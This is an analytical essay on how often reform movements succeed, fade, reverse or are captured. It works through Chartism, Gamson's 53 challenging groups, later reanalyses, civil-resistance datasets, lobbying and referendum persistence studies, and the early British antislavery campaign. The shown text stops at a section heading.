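# How often reform movements fail, reverse or are captured, and what this implies for AI safety advocacy

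## What counts as failure, reversal and capture

A reform movement is a sustained, organised effort to change a law, an institution, a technology's course or a moral norm. The campaigns against slavery and alcohol were reform movements, and so is AI safety advocacy, the effort to make governments and companies reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Some movements win lasting change, while others lose what they won, come under the control of people with different aims, or run out of members and money. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way. It gives a starting estimate for a new case before anyone considers its particulars.

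An advocate choosing between a modest demand and a sweeping one would like to know how often campaigners have won each kind, and how many years it took. A funder comparing a campaign with other uses of the money needs at least a rough probability of success. A sceptic may suspect that campaigners overrate their chances, and can compare their estimates with a base rate. *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?* (Harris, 2019) lists the grant-maker Open Philanthropy among several organisations that have consulted the history of social movements for this sort of guidance.

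After that inquiry, Harris trusted single histories less. After a century of work, historians still disagree about what caused the First World War. The lessons people draw from single cases also contradict each other: the First World War seems to show that escalation is a poor way to handle an aggressive power, and the Second that appeasement is. Harris puts more weight on patterns that recur across many movements. A base rate is about the simplest such pattern, but calculating one requires first defining the possible outcomes.

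### Five outcomes

Five will do for most purposes.

- Lasting success: the movement gets its main demand and the change holds. Parents petition for a pedestrian crossing outside a school, the council builds it, and it is still there when their grandchildren enrol.
- Reversal: the authorities grant the demand and later repeal or abandon it. A town closes its high street to cars, the shopkeepers revolt, and the next council lets the cars back in.
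- Capture: other people, often the ones the movement meant to restrain, take over its name, money, staff or standards for their own ends. Tenants form an association to stand up to their landlord, the landlord's agent becomes its chairman, and the association starts sending out letters in favour of rent rises.
- Fading: members, money and attention drain away before the main demand is met. Office workers campaign for a canteen, hold four meetings and stop replying to each other's messages.
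- Delayed adoption by others: the movement fades, and people outside it later do what it asked. A cycling club lobbies for a bike lane and disbands. Ten years on, the council builds the lane with a road-safety grant.

These categories overlap. The same movement can count as fading at one date and as delayed adoption at a later one. Capture is the hardest to code, because founders who have lost an argument often call the result capture when others see the movement as maturing. Classifying a case as capture requires evidence that the movement's goals changed, and a change of leaders is not enough.

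### Unit, demand and date

Two careful people can use the same five outcomes and still code one movement differently, because the result depends on three earlier choices. The first is whether to judge a particular organisation, the wider movement around it, or the idea, which may be older than both. The second is whether to judge it against what the movement formally demanded or what its members hoped that demand would achieve. The third is the date at which to judge it.

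The choice of demand alone can determine whether a movement counts as a failure. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, describes the Townsend movement, which began in 1934 and wanted the United States to pay $200 a month to everyone aged sixty or over, funded by a sales tax. Congress never adopted the plan, but in 1935 it passed the Social Security Act, partly under the movement's influence. The movement failed if judged by its stated demand, but it had made a large gain within about a year if its underlying demand was an income for the old.

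### Chartism, coded three ways

All three choices matter in the case of Chartism, the mass movement for parliamentary reform in Britain in the late 1830s and 1840s. Its name came from the People's Charter, which the London Working Men's Association published in May 1838. The Charter's six points were a vote for every man over 21, a secret ballot, constituencies of equal size, salaries for members of Parliament, no property qualification for members, and a general election every year.

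The established parties opposed all of this. The cabinet minister Thomas Macaulay told the Commons that universal suffrage was "utterly incompatible with the very existence of civilisation". Parliament rejected three great petitions. The signature counts in Chase's *Chartism* show the movement's rise and collapse: 1.3 million in 1839, more than 3.3 million in 1842 (about one adult in three), and 2 million in 1848. The leaders had boasted of 5 or 6 million for the 1848 petition, and the exaggeration embarrassed them from then on. The petition of 1849 drew 54,000 names and that of 1852 only 12,000.

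The first outcome to code is that of the organisation in 1850, and the code is "fading". The National Charter Association, founded in 1840 to direct the campaign, peaked at 50,000 subscribers in 1842. By 1850 the authorities had arrested many of the leaders, a revolutionary conspiracy exposed in August 1848 had badly damaged the movement's reputation, and Parliament had conceded none of the six points. The association struggled on as a small pressure group and held its last national convention in 1858. Nothing that happened after 1850 makes the code wrong.

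Now take the programme, in 1920.

| Demand in the Charter | Year of the change | Years after 1838 |
|---|---|---|
| No property qualification for MPs | 1858 | 20 |
| Secret ballot | 1872 | 34 |
| Equal electoral districts | 1885 (in part) | 47 |
| Salaries for MPs | 1911 | 73 |
| Vote for all men over 21 | 1918 | 80 |
| Annual general elections | never | – |

None of the Chartists' demands had been met by 1850. One had been met by 1860, two by 1880, three by 1890 and five by 1920. UK Parliament's *The Chartist Legacy* gives the usual summary that all but one had become law by 1918. By then the outcome counts as delayed adoption by others, because the Chartist organisation had ended sixty years earlier.

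Five out of six is a little generous, because Britain has moved towards equal districts since 1885 but has never strictly conceded them, as Roberts (2025) points out in *Chartism*. The number of demands also depends on the document. The original Charter had nine points, if one includes three on election procedure. The 1839 petition had five, leaving out equal districts, so its score would be four out of five. The 1842 petition had eight, including repeal of the union with Ireland. The points also differed in importance. Britain never adopted annual elections, which Chase stresses were as integral to the plan as the vote itself, because they were meant to turn MPs into delegates under their constituents' orders.

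Chartism does even worse when judged by its underlying demand. Chase sees the Charter as a means to a Parliament that would legislate for the majority. By 1842 the movement's formal aims also included abolishing the national debt and the standing army and cutting every legislative tie between the state and the Church of England, none of which has happened. The article *10th April of Spencer Walpole* finds "boundless, if inchoate, dreams of social reconstruction" behind Chartism, and far narrower hopes behind the Reform League, the working-class body that campaigned for the vote in the 1860s. Chase does credit the Chartists with many small victories, including gentler local application of the Poor Law, the harsh system of relief for the destitute.

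The third way to code Chartism is by whether it caused the later reforms or Parliament would have passed much the same laws without it. Roberts holds that elites made the concessions largely when it suited them and in ways that did little to reduce their power, but has no doubt that Chartism put the reforms on the agenda. That last claim seems right for the years just after the movement's collapse, since UK Parliament notes that by the 1850s MPs accepted further reform as inevitable.

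That claim is harder to sustain for the content of the laws. The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to most male householders in the towns. According to a review in Reviews in History, the historian Robert Saunders found in *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867* that governments of both parties had introduced reform bills since 1852, and that MPs wanted a settlement that would prevent democracy, not a first step towards it. Popular agitation in 1867 made further delay impossible, but Parliament decided what went into the Act. The Reform League and its allies organised that agitation, two decades after the last great Chartist petition. A historian writing on the University of Oxford's politics blog traces the Chartists' six points, as a package, to John Cartwright in the 1770s, decades before Chartism.

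West (1920), in *A History of the Chartist Movement*, concluded that the Chartists' achievement was a state of mind that made the later labour movement possible. That may well be true, but it is hard to see what evidence could refute it. The record shows, at most, that Chartism helped to make reform a lasting political issue. We can't tell how much it contributed to the laws of 1911 and 1918, because seventy years and a world war came in between.

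Chartism could be said to have faded, to have had most of its programme adopted by others, or to have contributed to the later reforms by an amount nobody can measure. Advocates and funders care most about a movement's contribution, because it bears on whether the effort was worth making, but it is the hardest of the three to establish from the historical record. Each case below covers an organised movement and reports the status of its main stated demand about ten and fifty years later, where that much time has passed. Counting from 1848, one of Chartism's six points had been met by 1858 and three by 1898.

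### Reference classes and selection bias

A base rate also needs a reference class, the set of past cases considered comparable with the new one. The choice of class affects the rate. Chartism's eventual success looks ordinary among European campaigns for manhood suffrage, since most of western Europe had adopted it by the 1920s, but remarkable among movements that had collapsed with none of their demands met. Cases in a narrower class resemble the new one more closely, but there are fewer of them.

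Selection bias can also affect which cases reach the list, if the way they are collected is connected with how they ended. A small group that gave up after two years may have left no minutes, newspaper or memoirs. Chartism left all of these, and a Reviews in History review of Chase's 2007 book *Chartism* reports over 100 books and articles on the movement in a single decade.

Uneven survival of records can more than double the apparent success rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 movements win, and that usable records survive for 90 per cent of the winners but only 30 per cent of the losers. A historian who reads everything will find 18 winners and 24 losers, and will report a success rate of 43 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. This happens even if the historian judges every recorded movement correctly, so reading the same archives more closely will not help.

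Choosing cases by how they ended does even more damage. *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, could recover from the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to it. The post uses five movements, selected for having begun among intellectuals, gained influence by persuasion, suffered a largely self-inflicted crisis and then declined: New Atheism, the French Saint-Simonians, the Technocracy movement, Moral Re-Armament and the early Quakers. Only the Quakers recovered, and the post concludes that "history base rates" count against effective altruism returning to its heyday.

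The sample includes only movements that declined, so it cannot show how often movements decline. The post takes the decline as given and examines what came next. Selection also affects its figure of one recovery in five. By the author's own account, the Quakers were the worst match of the five, and a key reason for including them was that they had recovered. Without them the rate is zero in four. A commenter offered another recovery, the British animal welfare society that lost its office, saw its main staff member jailed for its debts, and revived under royal patronage as the RSPCA. Adding it to the original five makes the rate two in six. The author also considered Chartism but left it out because it was a mass movement without a comparable scandal. Including it would have meant deciding whether a programme can recover when its movement does not.

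### How the cases were chosen

Random selection would avoid this trouble, but Seawright and Gerring explain in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that it works badly for a handful of cases, because a few random draws can easily miss what the researcher most needs to see. One alternative they discuss is to deliberately pick diverse cases that cover the range of whatever is under study. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* reports simulations in which diverse selection was among the methods that generally outperformed other common ones.

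The eight movements examined below are a diverse sample in this sense. British antislavery, American temperance, technocracy, population control, the nuclear freeze, molecular nanotechnology and ozone protection ended in widely different ways, and AI safety advocacy has not ended yet. Their aims range from the almost purely moral (slavery is a sin) to the mostly technical (certain chemicals destroy ozone). All eight are well documented, so the bias towards famous movements remains. Harris warns of a related bias, which is that researchers tend to pick the cases that seem at the outset to carry the clearest lessons, and those may be unrepresentative.

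A sample like this works somewhat like a case-control study in medicine. A doctor who compares 50 patients who have a disease with 50 people who don't may learn that the patients smoked more, but not how common the disease is, because the doctor chose the 50–50 split. Similarly, the eight movements can be used to test predictors of a movement's outcome, but the proportion that succeeded doesn't estimate how often movements succeed in general. For example, a movement that had backing from powerful people and still lost its gains counts against the claim that such backing secures a lasting win. With only eight cases, such tests are better at refuting a bold generalisation than at establishing a new one. Estimating a rate requires studies that listed movements first and looked up their outcomes afterwards, as William Gamson did with 53 American protest groups.

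## How often movements succeed: the counts

### Gamson's 53 groups

William Gamson, an American sociologist, drew his 53 groups at random from the hundreds that had challenged an opponent in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He called each a challenging group, meaning a single organisation that mobilises people to press demands on an opponent outside it. This unit is much smaller than a movement, and Chartism would have supplied several, each with its own result. Gamson published *The Strategy of Social Protest* in 1975, and Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, still rated it as perhaps the most systematic study of what protest achieves. In it, Gamson also argued against the pluralists, political scientists who saw American politics as fairly open to newcomers.

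Gamson coded each group on two outcomes. The first was acceptance, meaning that the group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. The second was new advantages, meaning that the people it spoke for got most of what it had asked for, during the campaign or in its aftermath. A group can gain one without the other. A university co-opts its student union if it gives the union a seat on its fees committee and then raises the fees anyway. It pre-empts the union if it freezes the fees but refuses to meet it.

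Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, puts the share of groups that won new advantages at 49 per cent, which is 26 of the 53. The breakdown usually cited for the two codes together is this:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response: 20 groups (38%) | Co-optation: 5 groups (9%) |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption: 6 groups (11%) | Collapse: 22 groups (42%) |

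The cells agree with Fuller's total, since 20 and 6 make 26. They also fit the statement in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) that most of Gamson's groups gained some form of success, since 31 of them, or 58 per cent, got recognition, concrete gains or both. Only 11 groups got one without the other, so the two mostly came together or not at all.

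A sample of 53 leaves a good deal of room for luck. Wilson's formula, a standard one for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a share *p* observed in *n* cases:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 26/53, *n* = 53 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95 per cent confidence), the range for the rate among all the groups on Gamson's list is about 36 to 62 per cent.

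Even that is too narrow, because the formula treats the groups as independent. The sociologist Morris Zelditch objected that one group's success may depend on the fate of another group in the sample. If a few unions in the same industry win together, their wins are closer to one observation than to several.

The figure may also be too high because even a random sample can only include groups that left records, and losers may have left fewer. At the survival rates assumed earlier, 90 per cent for winners and 30 per cent for losers, a recorded success rate of 49 per cent would imply a true rate of about 24 per cent. If records survived for 60 per cent of losers instead, the true rate would be about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the actual survival rates, but losers are unlikely to have left better records than winners, so 49 per cent is probably closer to an upper bound than to a central estimate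 for groups that try.

### What the successful groups had in common

Gamson compared the groups that won with those that lost, one characteristic at a time. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Groups also did better if they gave their members something outsiders could not get, such as strike pay, or if they were bureaucratic, centralised and free of splits. Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics did better than average, while groups that suffered violence did worse. Success depended little on whether the times were quiet or turbulent, though political crises did seem to matter.

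Groups also tended to fail when they had displacement goals, which are demands that would remove or replace the opponent rather than just change its conduct. Fuller gives the example of American labour, where unions that sought concessions from employers had some success, but early labour groups that wanted workers to take over and run the companies had none. Revolutionary groups that wanted to replace the government also failed.

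Comparing groups on one characteristic at a time can't separate the effects of characteristics that tend to occur together. If bureaucratic groups also tend to have modest goals, for example, they will win more often even if bureaucracy does nothing for them. Gamson had printed his whole dataset in the book, so other sociologists could test for this, and four teams did.

*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) analyzed the characteristics together in statistical models. The best predictor of success was the absence of a displacement goal, followed by the number of allies, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions against the opponent. The models explained most of the variation in how far the groups succeeded. But with only 53 groups and a long list of characteristics to choose from, a model can fit well partly by chance. Predicting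 the results of groups outside the sample would be a better test.

In 1981, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross asked whether a movement's outcome depended on the group, on third parties who might help or repress it, or on the wider situation. They concluded that it depended mainly on the group, and above all on its beliefs and goals.

Jack Goldstone disagreed with nearly all of this. In his 1980 reanalysis, he modelled the timing of each group's victory as a chance process and found that neither success nor its timing depended on the group's organisation or tactics. He argued that success depended on whether a broad national crisis occurred. If Goldstone is right, a base rate taken over 145 years mostly averages favourable and unfavourable periods, and a well-run group in a quiet decade may have to wait for a crisis.

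The last of the four, by Scott Frey and colleagues in 1992, is the most useful for judging which findings hold up. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, they ran their tests on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes, and one with their own changes. Their results suggested that having no displacement goal and having no factions were important for winning new advantages. They also accepted part of Goldstone's case and called for a model that included both strategy and circumstances.

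The result on displacement goals deserves more trust than the one on factions, because a group usually sets its goals before it wins or loses, but it may split because it is losing. The finding on bureaucracy is much less certain, and scholars still dispute whether formal organisation helps protest movements or tames them.

The finding on violence is also shaky. Giugni lists Steedly and Foley among those who confirmed it, but they themselves concluded that knowing whether a group used violence does little to predict its fate, because established groups react to violence so unpredictably. Studies of strikes conflict too. Violent strikes did worse than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, and a study of American labour conflicts found little evidence that violence helped strikers, but research on French strikes found that it did.

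All four reanalyses used the same 53 groups, so they show which of Gamson's results hold up under different methods, but not whether the results would hold in another country or century. Critics also noted the large proportion of trade unions in the sample. A union can win by getting one employer to sign a contract, which is a different task from getting a legislature to restrain an industry.

### The Townsend Plan and the limits of a yes-or-no code

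The Townsend Plan, the pension campaign described earlier, shows what a code for new advantages can miss. Its organisation gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but never got its $200 pension, so a coder would have to record "no" for new advantages.

Edwin Amenta, who has studied the organisation at length, found that it nonetheless had considerable influence. Where the Townsendites were well organised, the candidates they endorsed were more likely to win. Endorsed legislators significantly increased spending on old-age programmes, and the group's electoral work influenced senators' willingness to vote for an important pension bill.

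The $200 figure drew in elderly members, but opponents used it to turn the public against the bills the organisation sponsored, which offered much smaller pensions. The organisation was also far better at recruiting than at lobbying. Its Washington staff was small, and it could not present coherent testimony to Congress. A group with a more modest demand might have recruited fewer people but been counted as a success in Gamson's table.

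The code can also err the other way, because a coder who checks only whether a constituency gained what its organisations wanted could credit a group with something officials did for their own reasons. The US Labor Department's affirmative action rules benefited Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians, although their organisations had made little effort to obtain those benefits. White ethnic groups did seek them and failed.

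For this reason, Amenta and colleagues report, researchers have largely stopped asking whether a movement "succeeded" and now ask how much it influenced a particular outcome. This question is more useful to historians, but it makes a base rate harder to calculate, because influence comes in degrees and every study measures it differently.

### Why published studies look so favourable

Amenta and colleagues nevertheless tried to tally the studies' findings. They collected every article on the political effects of movements that appeared between 2001 and 2009 in four leading sociology journals and in *Mobilization*, the main specialist journal. The 45 articles covered 54 movements or movement organisations. They used each researcher's own judgement of how strong the influence was, and made that judgement themselves where the researcher had not.

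| Influence found | Movements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 | 33% |
| Moderate | 20 | 37% |
| Weak | 12 | 22% |
| None | 3 | 6% |
| Negative | 1 | 2% |

On this count, movements had strong or moderate influence in 70 per cent of cases, well above Gamson's 49 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from which movements sociologists choose to study. American civil rights and feminism account for 22 of the 54 cases. Only 3 of the 24 cases (12.5 per cent) on the three largest movements in the set (labour, black civil rights and feminism) showed weak influence or none. Among the other movements, 13 of 30 cases (43 per cent) showed weak influence, none or a negative effect.

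The same research group had identified 34 major families of American movements from coverage in the *New York Times* over the twentieth century. A rough correction is to count each family once and assume that the rest resemble the less famous movements in the journals. This lowers the share with strong or moderate influence from 70 to about 59 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because a movement has to be fairly prominent to get enough coverage to be counted as a family, and more prominent still to be studied by a sociologist.

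The choice of outcome also makes movements look more influential. Researchers examined one specific policy at a particular time in 40 of the 54 cases, and looked at several pieces of legislation or all the laws bearing on the movement's main issue in only 10. Someone who studies a single bill that a movement helped to pass will find influence, but may never count other bills the movement failed to stop.

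All but 4 of the 54 cases had at least one positive link between the movement and the outcome, but some of these links may be due to chance, because researchers could measure a movement by its protests, its membership or the density of its organisations. A researcher who tries ten unrelated measures, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" positive link by luck alone. Journals' preference for positive results would make this problem worse. Still, most of the studies controlled for rival explanations, and there is a solid case that the largest movements have changed some policies.

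In 47 of the 50 cases where protest had a positive effect, the effect depended on something else, such as a sympathetic party being in power. Protest had most influence on whether an issue reached the political agenda, and less on what the law said or whether it passed. Movements have had particular trouble influencing military policy, issues on which public opinion is very strong, and issues where a lot of money or power is at stake. One study found that antiwar protest had no effect on military spending.

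Amenta and colleagues conclude that nobody has settled how much movements matter in general. Some respected scholars think movements account for most important political change, while others think they rarely matter compared with parties, institutions and public opinion. Averaging the findings published in journals can't resolve this disagreement.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

The most famous success rate in this field comes from campaigns to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or secede, rather than from reform movements. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 such campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. By that test, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones.

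A longer list gives nearly the same averages. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports on 565 campaigns that had begun and ended since 1900:

| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns rose as high as 65 per cent in the 1990s, then fell below 34 per cent after 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent. A forecast made in 2012 from the century's average would have been much too optimistic about the next decade. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, estimates that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated.

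Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves probably explain more of the decline than tougher governments do. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but 1.3 per cent after 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied heavily on street demonstrations, which are quicker to organise than general strikes and easier for a government to wait out.

The comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns is now disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the results in Chenoweth and Stephan's book. They found that some results were misreported and that the advantage for nonviolence shrank or disappeared under reasonable changes to the models. They added that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. The book's web page now carries an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, both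 dated April 2026. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan issued a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, which is listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page.

For a base rate, missing failures are a bigger worry than the choice of model. Stephan and Chenoweth say their data may be biased towards success, because campaigns that police crush in the first week rarely enter the record. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, calls this a streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest. Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, describes a later version of the dataset that includes only campaigns that mobilised at least 1,000 people and had organisations linking their activities over time, criteria that many reform groups never meet.

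These campaigns are a poor match for a reform movement in a democracy. Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement. Every campaign to remove a ruler has a displacement goal in Gamson's sense, but about half of the nonviolent ones won. Their success doesn't refute Gamson's finding that displacement goals go with failure, because the typical campaign on the list was enormous (two per cent of today's American population would be nearly 7 million people). It suggests that his finding is about organisations of ordinary size in one fairly stable country.

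### Lobbying, and whether laws last

Ordinary lobbying is closer to what most advocates do. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists worked in Washington around the year 2000. Policy had not changed on about 60 per cent of them after roughly four years. The side with more money had surprisingly little advantage, as differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

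The 40 per cent figure is closer to an upper limit on how often people seeking a particular change got it within four years than to a success rate for reformers. Policy can change in a direction the reformers dislike, and some of the lobbyists who "failed to change policy" were being paid to keep it as it was. The figure also counts policy issues rather than movements, and a movement may work on the same issue for decades.

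The best evidence on whether wins last comes from Zachary Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy* (2023), which traced more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Whether a measure gets 50.5 or 49.5 per cent of the vote is largely chance, so the measures that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed in most other respects. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force decades later by over 40 percentage points, and the difference was still there after 20, 40 and even 100 years.

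Many of the measures that narrowly lost evidently did not catch up with the narrow winners, whereas they soon would have if reforms simply arrived when society was ready for them. This answers one of the doubts about Chartism, at least for measures of this kind. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over, so the result stands partly because nobody reopens the question.

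The figure is the gap between the share of barely passed measures that are later in force and the share of barely failed ones that are, so it isn't a reversal rate. If 75 of every 100 measures that barely passed are in force forty years later, and so are 30 of every 100 that barely failed because somebody revived them, the gap is 45 points and the reversal rate is 25 per cent. If 45 of every 100 that passed are in force and none of those that failed are, the gap is still 45 points but the reversal rate is 55 per cent. A gap of over 40 points does imply that more than 40 per cent of the measures that barely passed survived, so fewer than 60 per cent were reversed. The policies also cover many subjects, and most had no mass movement behind them and no determined industry working for repeal.

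### One recovery in five

The Forum post discussed earlier, *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline*, gives an informal rate for a narrower outcome, recovery after a crisis. Of its five movements, only the Quakers recovered, after tightening their discipline and reorganising in the 1660s. New Atheism split after a row in 2011 over sexual harassment and never reunited. The Saint-Simonians, French utopians of the early nineteenth century, lost their credibility after their leaders fell out and the authorities arrested one faction for offences against public morality. Technocracy lost its following after its forecasts failed. Moral Re-Armament, a Christian movement for personal reform, declined slowly after its founder publicly thanked heaven for Hitler in 1936.

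Wilson's formula gives a range of about 4 to 62 per cent for the post's count of one recovery in five. The range is 0 to 49 per cent without the Quakers (none in four) and 10 to 70 per cent with the RSPCA (two in six). All three ranges are compatible with recovery being very unlikely or roughly as likely as not, and they understate the uncertainty because the formula assumes a random sample, which these cases are not.

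A movement can produce results even if it never recovers. Moral Re-Armament never regained its former influence, but both founders of Alcoholics Anonymous had links to it and took inspiration from it. Coding the movement as "declined" is correct, but readers can learn very little from that code about what came out of the movement.

### The rates side by side

In the table, fit means resemblance to an organised campaign for a new law or restraint in a democracy.

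| Source | Unit and period | Rate | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson | 53 US challenging groups, 1800–1945 | 49% won new advantages (range 36–62%) | Fairly good; old, and heavy with trade unions |
| Amenta and colleagues | 54 movements in journal articles, 2001–2009 | 70% had strong or moderate influence | Right subject, but skewed to the largest movements |
| Stephan and Chenoweth | 323 campaigns against regimes or occupiers, 1900–2006 | 53% of nonviolent and 26% of violent campaigns succeeded | Poor; leaves out reform campaigns |
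| Chenoweth | Nonviolent campaigns of the same kind since 2010 | Under 34% succeeded | Poor, but shows how fast a rate can change |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 98 US lobbying issues, followed for about four years | About 60% saw no change in policy | Good for lobbying; too short for a movement |
| Freitas-Groff | Over 800 US state policies in close referendums since 1900 | Passing added over 40 points to the chance of being in force decades later | Good for how long laws last; few had a movement behind them |
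| Forum post | 5 declining movements, 17th to 21st century | 1 in 5 recovered (range 4–62%) | Weak; hand-picked |

Gamson's figure is the best starting point for an organisation with a definite demand. The estimate should be lower for a group that wants to displace its opponent, and probably for one whose opponent has a lot of money or military power at stake. None of the studies gives a reliable figure for how much lower.

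There is no usable rate for capture. Gamson's co-optation category, at 9 per cent, seems closest, but it covers groups that opponents recognised while conceding little. A captured group may have recognition and a growing budget while its new managers pursue something else, and a coder could easily record it as a full response. The campaign datasets stop following a movement within a year or two of its peak or its end, which is often too early to see who ends up running what it built. Freitas-Groff's data show whether a law is still in force, but not whether the industry it was meant to restrain now writes the rules under it. Finding that out requires following particular movements over decades.

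## British antislavery: a movement that faded, revived and won

Slavery in the West Indies ended 51 years after the British antislavery movement's founding committee was formed, and for about ten of those years there was barely a public movement. Twelve men, most of them Quakers, set up the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in May 1787. Nearly all of them wanted to end slavery itself, but they decided to ask only for a ban on the trade, in which British ships carried captives from Africa to the Americas, because freeing people already in the colonies would have meant overriding colonial assemblies and property rights. They also expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat the people they held better, and that slavery would gradually die out.

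The committee quickly recruited William Wilberforce, an MP and close friend of the prime minister, William Pitt. Pitt and his great rival Charles James Fox also supported abolition. Mass petitioning followed. About one in five people in Manchester signed a petition, even though the town sold cloth to the slave ships, according to *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017). Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican who had come to the subject through a university essay prize, travelled some 35,000 miles in seven years to find witnesses and set up local committees.

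The slave trade's defenders had more money and political influence than the abolitionists. *Henry Dundas* (Mullen 2021) cites estimates that about 60 MPs had West Indian connections in 1792, while about 30 were committed abolitionists. The planters' and merchants' lobby spent over £2,000 defending the trade in 1792–93, twice what the abolitionists spent attacking it. King George III privately sided with the planters, and so did most of the House of Lords.

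### The vote for "gradually"

The Commons rejected Wilberforce's first motion against the slave trade in April 1791 by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners responded with a boycott of West Indian sugar, led largely by women. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined, and sales of sugar from the colonies fell by a third to a half. The boycott weakened when a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, later Haiti, cut the world's supply and pushed up the price of British planters' sugar. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade and four supporting it. The petitions against it carried about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of eligible voters.

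On 2 April 1792 Wilberforce moved for immediate abolition. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed inserting the word "gradually". The Commons accepted his amendment by 193 to 125 and then passed the amended resolution by 230 to 85. Later that month it again rejected immediate abolition, by 158 to 109, and chose 1 January 1796 as the end date. The Lords insisted on hearing their own evidence, delayed until the session ended and never agreed to the plan.

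Historians still argue about how much Dundas was to blame for the delay in abolishing the slave trade. British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans across the Atlantic between 1793 and the end of the trade. Mullen calls Dundas a "great delayer" and shows that he was negotiating with the Jamaica planters within days of the vote. His plan would have ended the trade in 1800, but it needed the consent of colonial assemblies that planters controlled. McCarthy (2023), in *Bad History*, objects to a plaque in Edinburgh that in effect blames him alone. The objection seems fair, because immediate abolition lacked a majority in the Commons even at the height of the petitioning, and the Lords would probably have stopped it. But Dundas gave MPs a way to vote for abolition without bringing it about, and in 1796, when the trade was due to end, he spoke against ending it.

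### The view from 1797

| Year | Proposal before the Commons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Abolish the trade | 88 | 163 |
| 1792 | Abolish it gradually | 230 | 85 |
| 1793 | Take up abolition again | 53 | 61 |
| 1795 | Abolish the trade | 57 | 78 |
| 1796 | Abolish the trade | 70 | 74 |
| 1798 | Abolish the trade | 83 | 87 |
| 1804 | Abolish the trade (first vote) | 124 | 49 |
| 1805 | Abolish the trade | 70 | 77 |
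| 1806 | Ban the supply of foreign colonies | 35 | 13 |
| 1807 | Abolish the trade | 283 | 16 |

In 1797, ten years after it began, the movement looked close to dead. Clarkson had retired in 1794 with his health broken. Local committees had stopped meeting, and a law of 1795 limited public meetings to fifty people. Britain had been at war with revolutionary France since 1793, so any popular cause looked like sympathy for the enemy, and slaveholders blamed the abolitionists for the revolt in Saint-Domingue. The British army had begun buying enslaved men, which made the government a customer of the slave trade. In 1797 the Commons voted 99 to 63 to leave the matter to the colonial assemblies, asking them to improve conditions until the trade was no longer needed.

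That observer would have coded the movement as fading, and would have been right about the organisation. When Clarkson resumed his travels in 1805, he found that young people knew almost nothing about the issue, because the committee had circulated no books for eight or nine years. But his old supporters were still loyal.

There were some hopeful signs in 1797. Wilberforce was still in Parliament and kept proposing abolition. He had lost by only four votes in 1796, when several supporters were reportedly at the opera, and he would lose by four again in 1798. Many of his opponents admitted that the slave trade was wrong and argued only about when to end it. Chartism never had allies as powerful as Pitt and Fox, or a comparable base in Parliament to rely on when its popular support faded.

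But these signs are easy to overrate now. Fewer than 150 of more than 550 MPs voted in 1796, and a win would only have sent the bill to the Lords. Harris warns of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe they would have predicted it, although the average effect across 122 studies was fairly small. A sensible forecaster in 1797 would have thought abolition within ten years unlikely, but it became law in 1807.

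### A war measure

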